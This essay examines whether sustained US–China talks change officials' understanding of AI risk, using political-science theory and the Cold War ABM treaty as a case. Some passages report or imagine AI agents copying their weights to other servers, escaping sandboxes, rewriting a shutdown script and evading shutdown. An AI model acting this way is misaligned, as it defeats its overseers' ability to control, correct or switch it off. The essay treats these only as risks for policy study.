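# Whether sustained US–China dialogue changes how officials understand AI risk

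## What does it mean to say that talks change how officials understand AI risk?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people from both countries have been meeting privately to discuss its dangers since before their governments began official talks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run one series of private meetings with Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019 (Brookings, 2025). The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them. Washington calls the resumed talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

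People support these talks for many reasons, and one of the reasons is a claim about learning. Repeated contact, on this view, teaches officials on both sides to think about AI's dangers with the same concepts, and once they do, agreements that were out of reach become possible. Hardly anyone disputes the mild version, in which people leave a meeting knowing more about the other side than when they arrived. The strong version is a chain of four links:

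1. Contact: people from the two countries meet, more than once, and discuss AI risk.
2. Conceptual change: some of them come away with concepts or beliefs that they did not hold before.
3. Transmission: they carry the change into their own governments.
4. Policy: their governments act differently because of it.

The claim is true only if the policy changed because of the talks. If Beijing would have tightened its AI rules anyway, for example after a bad accident, the claim is false even though the meetings took place and the policy changed. A causal chain like this is also less likely to hold than it looks. If each of the last three links has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held (the figure is invented), the whole chain holds about one time in three.

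In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official who took part in unofficial talks came close to claiming all four links. The American side had set up a role-play in which an algorithm's mistake causes one made-up country's weapon to hit another's plane and kill the pilot. Those involved quickly saw that nobody would believe it was a mistake unless the military had already done extensive work on safety and transparency and could prove it. The official called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss broad principles and now saw that detail served their own interest. Afterwards, former officials on the American side would brief old colleagues, sometimes over a beer. Another participant, also anonymous, thought that without such meetings AI would probably not have been among the seven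 deliverables of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit.

This testimony comes from people with a stake in the talks. They know the American side first-hand, but the participant said only that one hopes the same thing happens on the Chinese side. The exercise concerned autonomous weapons, a narrower topic than most of what people now mean by AI risk, and an item on a summit agenda is not yet a policy.

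### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort talks by who attends. In official talks, or Track 1, governments send their own representatives. In semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts but attend in a personal capacity. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one in Beijing on 25 August 2026, where people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans, including people from the Asia Society. AI was one of several topics. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua series, bring together private experts, many of them retired officials.

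Less official formats let officials speak more candidly. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), an official who attends in a personal capacity can go beyond the government's talking points and suggest ideas without fear that they will become public. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings series, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can deny everything that comes out of unofficial talks, adopt the ideas they like and drop the rest. But the freer the setting, the further it tends to be from anyone who can make decisions, so the conditions that help participants rethink AI risk also make it harder for their new understanding to reach government. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, also warn that participants who speak too freely might reveal how to build more dangerous systems, or how advanced their own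 country's systems are, and they recommend topics that carry little risk of either.

USIP's experts tell organisers to plan for what they call transfer, through confidential briefings and memos to officials or speeches and op-eds for the public. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, Yaqi Li, treats transmission as the central problem. Li argues that the Americans who attend unofficial talks and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional worlds. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have written a glossary of AI terms, but no mechanism feeds it into the work of NIST, the US standards agency. Chinese researchers often work closer to the state, which gives them a more direct route to officials but leaves their American counterparts unsure whether they are hearing a personal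 view or an official line. DefenseScoop's former official was relaxed about this, assuming that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans and that a report through Chinese intelligence would arrive sooner.

### The two dangers

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm on a very large scale. The usual example is someone with little training in biology who makes a pathogen with an AI model's help and then releases it. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

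Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) means that AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might copy itself onto rented servers when its operators try to switch it off, until they no longer know where all the copies are. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them in that way, and enough access to the outside world to do damage. In February 2026, they reported early signs of these abilities in laboratories, including a study in which a model copied code and weights that researchers had presented as its own to new servers. They judged that no current system had the abilities at the level needed for loss of control, and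 reported wide disagreement among experts over whether one ever will. By September, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel could cite, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, AI agents that had escaped their sandbox, the sealed space in which developers test them, and hacked other companies.

Both governments already oppose the people who would misuse AI, often terrorists, but taking loss of control seriously means worrying about their own laboratories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese regulators are occupied mainly with what AI systems write and show. It predicts that proposals about bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical fields will get further than proposals about loss of control. If that is right, agreement on misuse is weak evidence that talks change how officials understand AI risk, since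 each government could have reached that view alone. A real change in how Chinese officials see loss of control would be stronger evidence.

### Words, beliefs and interests

Officials' understanding of AI risk includes three things that can change separately. The first is their vocabulary, meaning the terms they use and how they define them. The second is their beliefs, such as whether the odds of losing control of an AI system are one in a hundred or one in a million. The third is what their government sees as its interests, such as whether a limit on training large models would protect the country or hold it back.

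Vocabulary is the easiest of these to observe. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides in his talks understood lethal autonomous weapons differently and talked past each other until both wrote down their definitions. An American might say "system" where the Chinese word was translated as "platform". A similar problem led to the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from 2024, explains that the teams compared the definitions each government had published, without trying to agree on one for each term. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that the work helped to map where the two sides' perceptions of risk differ. A common vocabulary can therefore show people that they disagree more than they had thought.

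Suppose a division chief in a Chinese ministry that oversees industry attends six meetings in two years. Before the first, her memos never mentioned loss of control. By the last, she uses *shikong* just as her American counterparts use the English phrase, and she drafts a sentence about it for her minister's next speech. Her vocabulary has changed, but in private she would still put the chance of loss of control happening in her lifetime at nearly nil. Her ministry still wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones as fast as they can, and still counts any limit on training as a loss. She adopted the phrase because the Americans expected it and because officials who use it get sent to the next meeting.

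If the fourth meeting frightened her and she now thinks the danger is real, her belief has changed. She may still conclude that China must build advanced AI first because the Americans will be careless, which would leave her view of the national interest unchanged or make it more hardline. Anyone who reads only the minister's speech will find the same sentence in both cases. The same could happen with an American official.

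Two sides can also use the same words for different aims. Kimmel notes that Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI could have meant protecting users or protecting China's technology and national security from foreigners. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) adds to the ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security".

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether talking can change what states consider their interests. Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of studies on epistemic communities (networks of recognised experts whom governments consult), argued that when a problem is technical and uncertain, the way specialists describe it can shape what leaders take their country's interests to be. In a note, he points out that even Robert Gilpin, who explained world politics chiefly by power, accepted that states occasionally "learn to be more enlightened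 in their definitions of their interests". Theories of socialization, the process by which people in repeated contact take on a group's concepts and norms, try to explain how such changes happen.

### What hangs on the answer

Supporters of the talks rely on the claim that dialogue changes officials' understanding more than they sometimes admit. Few of them expect a treaty, and without a signed agreement, what people learn is most of what a meeting can achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the two governments to lay the groundwork for a common understanding rather than pursue specific outcomes. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, still asked for a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiations. The Center for American Progress,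 a think tank in Washington, told readers in September not to expect a treaty but urged both sides to share their concerns about loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cares less about whether the two countries agree to do the same things than about whether each gets better at building AI safely.

Sceptics answer that states respond to power and events, and that agreeing on wording requires no concessions. A government can endorse the phrase "loss of control" without giving up any chips. Kimmel favours talks but sets out the case against them fairly. Either side may want a line for a fractious summit document, a reputation as a responsible power, or a way to stall binding rules. Any of those motives would lead officials to adopt the vocabulary of AI risk without changing their beliefs.

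Events may have changed officials' views instead, and this explanation is harder to rule out. MacCarthy and Schonander based their case for new talks on security concerns after the limited release of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress cited recent incidents with rogue AI. The same events could have alarmed officials in Beijing without any meeting. Officials' worry about AI may even have led to the talks. Edelman says the Brookings series rests on mutual interest, not great trust, which suggests that governments allow such talks when they are already worried about AI.

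Veterans of the talks also disagree with one another. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, found through Kimmel's contacts and their referrals. Still, if talking with Chinese officials reliably brought the two sides' views closer together, the former officials would probably be more hopeful than they are.

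The US government's stated aims for the 2026 dialogue hardly depend on anybody changing their mind. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their interests "will not always coincide". Such a channel can serve governments that disagree about nearly everything, as long as both sides answer calls. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call during the spy balloon dispute of 2023.

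### What the evidence can reach

We can use theory to describe what each link should look like if it exists, and past diplomacy on nuclear weapons and climate to study cases whose outcomes are known. For AI itself, the evidence consists mostly of documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) uses them to look for perceptions of risk and approaches to governance that the two countries share. It notes that both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The declaration is good evidence of the vocabulary both governments accepted, but it cannot show whether the officials who cleared the text believed it. China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit the following year, which the paper treats as a sign that the consensus had limits.

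There is no public record of what officials on either side privately believe about AI risk, before or after a meeting. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies involved, warns that their internal politics are "really hard to understand from the outside" and that parts of his account are informed speculation. Participants' accounts fill some of the gap, but most of those in English are by Americans describing what their Chinese counterparts think. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, report on six days in Shanghai and Beijing that April, when they presented the case about loss of control to researchers, officials and people from industry. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They can vouch for the contact and the interest people showed, but can only guess what any listener concluded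 afterwards.

The dates on documents can at least rule out some claims that talks had an effect. If a Chinese ministry wrote about loss of control before its officials or advisers had discussed it with any American, it cannot have learned the phrase from those discussions. If the phrase appears soon after a meeting, in wording close to what people used there, the timing fits the four-link account. It also fits other explanations, because Chinese officials can read American research and follow the same incidents in the news.

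## How could repeated contact change what an official believes?

Political scientists have two main accounts of how years of meetings could change an official's view of a danger. In the first, leaders face a problem they do not understand, and the specialists they ask for help shape how they see it. In the second, people at the meetings copy one another, seek approval and sometimes persuade one another. Scholars developed both accounts by studying other subjects, such as the ozone layer, whaling and European citizenship law.

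### Leaders who do not know what to think

Peter Haas set out the expert account in his 1992 *Introduction*, which starts from cases where nobody in office can say how some physical or social process works, or what will happen if the government interferes with it. This differs from uncertainty about what rivals intend, which governments are used to handling with spies, diplomats and rules of thumb. For example, leaders deciding whether to ban chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, faced a hypothesised threat to an invisible layer of ozone seven to fifteen miles up. Raw measurements would not have helped them much without someone to explain what the measurements meant.

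Leaders do not always notice how little they understand, so it often takes a crisis to make them ask experts for advice. Sometimes the experts cause the alarm themselves, when newspapers report a new finding. The experts then explain the causes and effects, and leaders may realize that their interests are not what they had thought. For example, a government that learns that chemicals released in one country thin the ozone over others discovers that it has an interest in what foreign factories make. Experts also narrow the options by convincing leaders that some policies cannot work, though the leaders still make the choice.

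In the last step, experts take jobs in advisory bodies, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where they can keep applying the same beliefs after the alarm has passed. Their ideas spread to other countries through conferences, journals and joint research, and through governments that have adopted the ideas and press others to do the same. Haas expected a group that had won such posts to keep its influence until a new crisis cast doubt on its advice. He thought experts could have even more influence when leaders are regulating something for the first time and have no strong views about it, which describes AI in 2023 fairly well.

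Knowledge alone does not make a group of experts an epistemic community. Haas required four things of its members:

1. Shared values, which give them a reason to act on the problem.
2. Shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how different policies would affect it.
3. Shared tests of validity, so that they agree on what counts as good evidence in their field.
4. A common policy enterprise, meaning that they apply their skills to the same set of problems in the belief that people will be better off for it.

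This definition leaves out many of the people who attend US–China talks on AI, since few retired generals or former ambassadors would meet all four criteria on the subject. Economists as a whole are only a profession in Haas's sense, because they share methods but no cause, though a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. An interest group has a cause but will defend it whatever the facts. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, which is a demanding standard. If he is right, the contact that matters most may be between scientists, at conferences that no diplomat attends. A Chinese official could change her mind without ever meeting an American, because her adviser had worked with American researchers for ten years.

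### Copying, pressure and persuasion

Theories of socialization start with the people taking part in a dialogue rather than the problem they are discussing. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, Alastair Iain Johnston (2001) complained that other scholars had neglected socialization, partly because changes in what states want are hard to observe.

Jeffrey Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguished three ways an institution can change the people who take part in it. In strategic calculation, an official goes along because the rewards make it worthwhile. In role playing, he behaves as others in the forum do, without working out each time whether he benefits or agrees. In normative suasion, other people's arguments convince him. Johnston, in *Social States*, a book on China's part in international security institutions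 between 1980 and 2000, also describes three: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. Mimicking is copying what others say and do in order to cope with an unfamiliar setting. Social influence works through praise, status and embarrassment. Persuasion is the same as normative suasion, and Checkel (2004) connects it with deep cooperation, in which people's preferences or identities shift. An official who has only copied others or responded to praise may not have changed his beliefs at all.

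These mechanisms work under different conditions. Strategic calculation requires someone who can offer a reward. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argued that the conditions for joining the European Union and NATO were necessary for lasting compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. Neither Washington nor Beijing can offer the other anything like membership. Mimicking should be strongest when the setting is new and the other participants already have routines to copy, so it ought to appear in the first round or two of talks. Social influence requires an audience that can see what the official does and whose approval he wants, so a large public summit suits it better than a private workshop.

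Persuasion has the longest list of conditions. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, defined it as convincing someone through argument, without overt coercion and with some freedom on the listener's part to say no. He thought it more likely to work when:

- the issue is new, or a crisis or policy failure has given the listener a reason to think again;
- the listener has few settled beliefs that clash with the message;
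- the speaker is a respected member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong;
- the speaker argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands;
- they talk in private, away from political pressure.

Checkel took these conditions from social psychology and called them preliminary. He then tested them in Germany and Ukraine, interviewing 85 people to study why each country did or did not follow the Council of Europe's new norms on citizenship and minority rights. Germany's citizenship law dated from 1913 and was based on descent, and its officials responded mainly to domestic campaigns and to what they stood to gain or lose. Ukraine was a new state with centralised institutions and many political novices, and persuasion explained more of what happened there. The result is encouraging because Checkel had chosen two countries that differed in these ways, but two cases cannot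 show which of the five conditions caused the difference.

US–China talks on AI meet some of these conditions and fall far short of one. Loss of control was new to most officials in 2023, and unofficial talks are private. But neither country's officials belong to a group that the other's hope to join. An engineer may have a better chance of persuading a fellow engineer. Officials with no settled beliefs about AI may still have firm beliefs about the other country, including that its warnings are meant to slow their own country down. The conditions can also conflict. A serious accident would make officials more willing to reconsider their beliefs, but it would also draw in ministers, legislators and the press, leaving few conversations about AI free of politics. Changing officials' beliefs would not always be good, since Checkel points out that groupthink, in which a close group talks itself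 into a poor decision, is also a kind of social learning.

### New means and new goals

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished simple learning, in which new information leads people to change their means but not their goals, from complex learning, in which they see that their goals conflict and rank them differently. He looked at five areas of the nuclear relationship, including the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them and their spread to other countries, and found that the two superpowers had learned more in some areas than in others. Officials' learning about AI could be similarly uneven, so evidence that they had learned about misuse would be weak evidence that they had learned about loss of control.

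Nye's distinction helps to separate learning from adaptation, in which wording or behaviour changes but beliefs do not. The division chief adapted when she took up *shikong* only because the Americans expected it. Suppose her ministry plans for Chinese companies to match the best American models by 2030. If test results convince its engineers that AI agents can evade a shutdown command, and the ministry starts paying for shutdown tests so that no accident will upset the plan, it has learned in Nye's simple sense. With complex learning, the ministry's leaders might decide that the rush to catch up is itself part of the danger, because hurried laboratories in both countries skip tests, and accept a later date if the Americans slow down too.

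Learning here means a changed belief about AI or a changed goal. An official who discovers which phrases please Americans has only changed a belief about Americans, and counting that as learning about AI risk would make nearly every meeting a success. A government can also change course because a new minister brings different beliefs into office, even if no individual official has changed their mind.

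### One official and four rounds of talks

Mr Lin is a hypothetical deputy director in China's industry ministry. Over two years he attends four rounds of AI talks with Americans and delegates from several other countries. Before the first round, he has written nothing about loss of control over AI. A few months after the fourth, his ministry publishes a draft standard that requires companies to test whether they can shut down their AI agents, and Lin gives a speech in favour of it.

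The official may simply have copied other delegations' standards. Perhaps the other delegates praised China's promises in the second round, then embarrassed him in the third by asking what China had done to keep them. The Americans may have agreed to share testing methods if China adopted a standard. Or an engineer may have shown him the log of a test in which an agent rewrote its own shutdown script, and he could not dismiss it.

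An observer would need more than the speech to tell these apart. It would be most revealing to see the official in a hostile setting, such as a closed meeting with executives and planners who think loss of control is a story Americans tell to hold China back.

| Cause | Public speeches | Internal documents | Before the hostile audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | The phrase appears early, close to the foreign wording, with little explanation | Passages copied from foreign standards, with no reasons | He says that this is international practice and cannot say much more |
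| Social pressure | He uses the phrase mostly at international events, seldom at home | Notes on how other delegations received China and what they might say next | He defends the standard as good for China's image and offers to soften it |
| Bargaining | The phrase comes and goes with the deal | Lists of what each side gives and gets | He points to what China received and to the exceptions in the text |
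| Persuasion | He makes the same argument at home and abroad, with Chinese examples | Test results, estimates of the danger, requests for money | He says that the danger is real and puts up with the criticism |

The table relies on a point Checkel makes about interviews. People who pretend to agree tend to give different reasons in different settings, while people convinced by an argument give much the same reasons everywhere. People who are merely copying have few reasons to give in any setting. When he could, Checkel interviewed the same people again and asked them to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion by how well each described what had happened in the meetings.

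Public speeches do little to distinguish the four causes, as an example with invented numbers shows. An observer starts by giving Lin a 20 per cent chance of having been persuaded. A persuaded official would use the phrase in a speech 90 per cent of the time, and an unpersuaded one who has sat through four rounds would use it 80 per cent of the time. Hearing Lin use it therefore raises the chance only to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 22 per cent. Defending the standard on its merits before the hostile audience would be stronger evidence, because a persuaded official might do that half the time and an unpersuaded one 5 per cent of the time. If Lin did so, the chance would rise from 20 to about 71 per cent.

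Even what an official says to a hostile audience can mislead us about his beliefs. A convinced official who values his career may keep quiet, and a good negotiator can argue for things he does not believe. Motives can also be mixed. Lin could copy a phrase in the first round, enjoy the approval it brought him in the second, and come to believe it by the fourth.

Even if Lin was persuaded, the talks may not have been the cause, since reading the same test log in Beijing might have persuaded him too. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, before, during and after the experts' involvement. The best comparison for Lin would be a colleague of the same rank in a neighbouring bureau who read the same papers but did not attend the talks. If she backs the standard at the same time and for the same reasons, the talks probably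 made little difference.

### Do interests choose the ideas?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, reply that governments hear many ideas and adopt the ones that suit them, so an idea that seems to have changed policy was only the one leaders found convenient. Haas concedes much of this. He reports that early studies of technical cooperation found governments no readier to give up their autonomy on technical matters than on security, and less willing to coordinate as they came to see the political drawbacks. Research on science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and did not last. In the same 1992 volume, John Ikenberry studied the economists who worked on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, and Haas takes from his study that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics. AI is far from such an area,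 because both governments treat it as a source of national power.

Haas answers that leaders' interests can determine which ideas they accept only when leaders know what their interests are, and in a crisis they may not. A Chinese leader who wants China to be powerful cannot tell from that alone whether to delay a model that might escape its developers' control, because the right choice depends on a fact about AI. Realists could respond that a leader in doubt will fall back on comparing what each country would lose, and will reject any limit that hurts his own country more than its rival. I think that is probably true of most decisions about chips and large training runs. It is less convincing for a shutdown test, which is inexpensive and protects whoever runs it. Haas also mentions atmospheric scientists employed by a corporation who kept to their scientific beliefs about ozone against the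 company's immediate economic needs, so employers do not always get the ideas they want from their experts.

A subtler version of the objection is that leaders choose their experts. They can appoint advisers who agree with them, use the advice to justify a decision they have already made, and blame the advisers if it goes wrong. Haas accepts that this happens, but adds that experts brought in for political reasons sometimes take a policy further than the leaders intended. For AI, dates help a little in separating cause from effect. If a scientist who worries about loss of control became an adviser only after the government had begun to write about the danger, the appointment is more likely to be a result of the government's change of view than its cause.

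Better understanding can also make agreement less likely. Haas cites Robert Rothstein's work on international commodity arrangements, where new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. Officials who learned a great deal about AI might similarly conclude that neither side could check whether the other was keeping to a limit on training.

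### Whether AI experts form one community

Haas's account works best when experts agree, but Bengio and colleagues reported that experts disagree about loss of control. Haas observed that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions. A government that wants to dismiss loss of control can find a well-qualified scientist who thinks it far-fetched.

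That rules out a single epistemic community covering all AI researchers, but a smaller one could still exist, just as Keynesians might form one within economics. Some researchers in both countries share the belief that the danger is serious and want governments to act on it. They probably fall shortest on the third criterion, shared tests of validity. If a model copies itself to another server in a laboratory exercise, some researchers take that as a warning about the real world, while others think it shows only what the exercise prompted the model to do. Experts on biological misuse can at least test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help than without it, so a community with common tests looks easier to form in that field.

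Experts who agree with one another still have rivals. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same volume, covers three groups that Haas distinguishes: cetologists, who study whales; managers in the whaling industry; and environmentalists. Haas counts it among the cases in which an expert community influenced negotiations by framing the issue early, and among those in which experts identified specific policies for governments to adopt.

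The later history of whaling shows the limits of that kind of influence. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits, voted to suspend commercial whaling. Environmentalists had demanded this for a decade, and the commission's scientific committee had not recommended it. Whale scientists could estimate how many whales a population could lose without shrinking, which gave them authority while governments were arguing about numbers. They had much less once the argument was about whether people should hunt whales at all. AI researchers may be in a similar position. They can measure how often a model evades shutdown in a test, but officials will not feel bound to defer to them on how much of that risk a country should accept to stay ahead of its rival.

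## Did contact with American experts change Soviet thinking about nuclear weapons?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all of their cities undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Each country could keep two bases of interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles, and the two governments later cut the limit to one. Five years before the treaty, the Soviet premier had told the Americans that such defences were a good thing. American scientists had been telling Soviet scientists the opposite since at least 1964, so the treaty is an obvious possible case of talks changing a rival government's mind.

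### Why a shield could be dangerous

Some strategists wanted to limit missiles that protect cities because they could also shield a country that attacked first from retaliation. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 1,000 nuclear missiles, and A builds interceptors that can stop 100. If B attacks first with everything it has, 900 missiles get through and the interceptors make little difference. If A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's missiles on the ground, A's interceptors can stop all 100 that B has left to fire back.

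The shield is therefore worth most to A if A starts the war. B's leaders can work this out too, so they have a reason to fire in a crisis before they lose their missiles, and to build more missiles in calmer times. On this reasoning, both countries are safer if neither can protect its people. Scientists often added the simpler objection that the interceptors would not work, because an attacker could fool them with cheap decoys.

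Many Americans found the reasoning hard to accept. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), a study of how the idea of nuclear arms control spread, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg on how American officers reacted. Most thought the theory odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, or defend its own cities even if it could.

### How the idea reached Moscow, according to Adler

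Adler argues that the treaty grew out of ideas that an American epistemic community developed in the late 1950s. Its members included physicists, many of whom had worked in wartime weapons laboratories, and economists and mathematicians from the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. Jerome Wiesner came to arms control after running the staff of the Gaither study, an official review of American defences. The study convinced him that no amount of spending could protect the population in a global nuclear war. In 1960, the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and a 20,000-copy printing of the enlarged edition sold out. Adler describes the group as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, which makes it less united than Haas's definition suggests.

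Its members then took their ideas into government. Matthew Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control in about 1960. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, Bundy was national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, and Kissinger later held that post under Nixon. By the mid-1960s, President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences.

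Meanwhile, scientists from both countries were meeting at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. At the twelfth, in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, reports that American scientists proposed a treaty in conversations with Soviet colleagues that year. He credits two senior Soviet scientists with later helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1965, a smaller group of Americans and Soviets, named after the Harvard scientist Paul Doty, began a series of meetings that lasted ten years.

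Soviet thinking was slow to change. At an official 1958 Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates often said they expected to convince the other side by logic. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts saw no interest in this technical approach among Soviet military planners. In November 1964, ten months after the Udaipur conference, the Soviet army paraded what looked like a missile interceptor, which Western analysts called Galosh.

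In June 1967, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain why both countries should limit missile defences. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. He may also have wondered how much the Americans believed their own argument. That September, McNamara warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons, but also announced that the United States would build a light missile defence called Sentinel.

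Soviet leaders agreed to talks the following year, and in April 1970 their negotiators accepted in principle that both sides should have very few interceptors. The treaty came almost fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference, just over eight after Udaipur and almost five after Glassboro. Adler sees this as a kind of evolution, in which a government selects an idea, keeps it and passes it on to others. But the Soviet position changed in less than three years, after a decade of contact with little visible effect. Either the scientists had made a quick decision possible, or something else changed in the late 1960s.

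### A closed system with a few open doors

The Soviet Union seemed an unlikely place for outsiders to influence policy. The Communist Party decided which scientists could meet foreigners, and its decisions were slow. In January 1960, Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. The head of the Soviet academy had to put the request to the party's Central Committee, whose Secretariat took it up seven weeks after Rotblat wrote. According to Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's later book on these networks, American and Soviet officials were also inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

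Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that the same centralisation made scientists powerful once they had access to the leadership. A Soviet scientist had to persuade only a handful of people, and if the leader agreed, no elected legislature or free press could block the decision. The case of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, shows how fast this could happen. After seven years of internal exile, he argued in public that President Reagan's planned missile defence would never be very effective, so Gorbachev should stop making cuts in nuclear weapons conditional on limiting it. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the Soviet leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had also urged the change, in a memo in February 1987.

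In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) describes a campaign to end nuclear testing in which he took part. On 30 July 1985, a few months after becoming leader, Gorbachev halted Soviet tests for the rest of the year and offered to extend the halt if the Americans stopped too. The Reagan administration refused, arguing partly that nobody could verify a halt. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might do the checking. Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers, though von Hippel and his colleagues had not known this in 1983 and 1984.

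The two men brought Western groups to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. By July, a team of seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had set up the first of three stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov briefed the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country. Many members disliked opening a secret site while the Americans opened nothing. Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov told von Hippel that he had apologised and said the Americans were already there.

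Gorbachev had halted the tests before Velikhov and von Hippel met in Copenhagen, and von Hippel writes that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers already wanted to end the arms race. The Americans gave him a way to show that his country was keeping its word. In Nye's terms, this was closer to simple learning, a new means to an old goal, than to a change of goals. Contact may have mattered earlier too. Evangelista's sources include a June 1984 speech by Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who led an international doctors' movement against nuclear war, calling for a "unique initiative". Lown's Soviet partner in the movement, Evgeny Chazov, was a doctor to the Kremlin leadership. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 probably also influenced Gorbachev's decisions to extend the halt and support the seismic project.

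Evangelista found that after Soviet politics opened up in the period following 1989, supporters of disarmament could speak more freely but had less effect on policy. Their opponents could speak more freely too, and military officers in the new parliament argued for more tests unless the Americans agreed to stop. In the United States, senior officials disliked the seismic project, but their views seemed to make little difference because junior officials handled the paperwork by the usual rules. These junior officials approved exports of sensitive equipment fairly smoothly but caused problems over visas.

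### What else could explain the treaty?

The simplest alternative explanation is cost. Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic programme, and wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. Adler himself says that Soviet leaders signed partly because they hoped to move money to the civilian economy. They could have signed for that reason while still thinking that defences were good in principle. But whether a defence is worth its price depends on how well it works, and American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that it would work badly. The cost explanation may therefore include some learning about effectiveness, but it does not require anyone to have believed that defences were dangerous.

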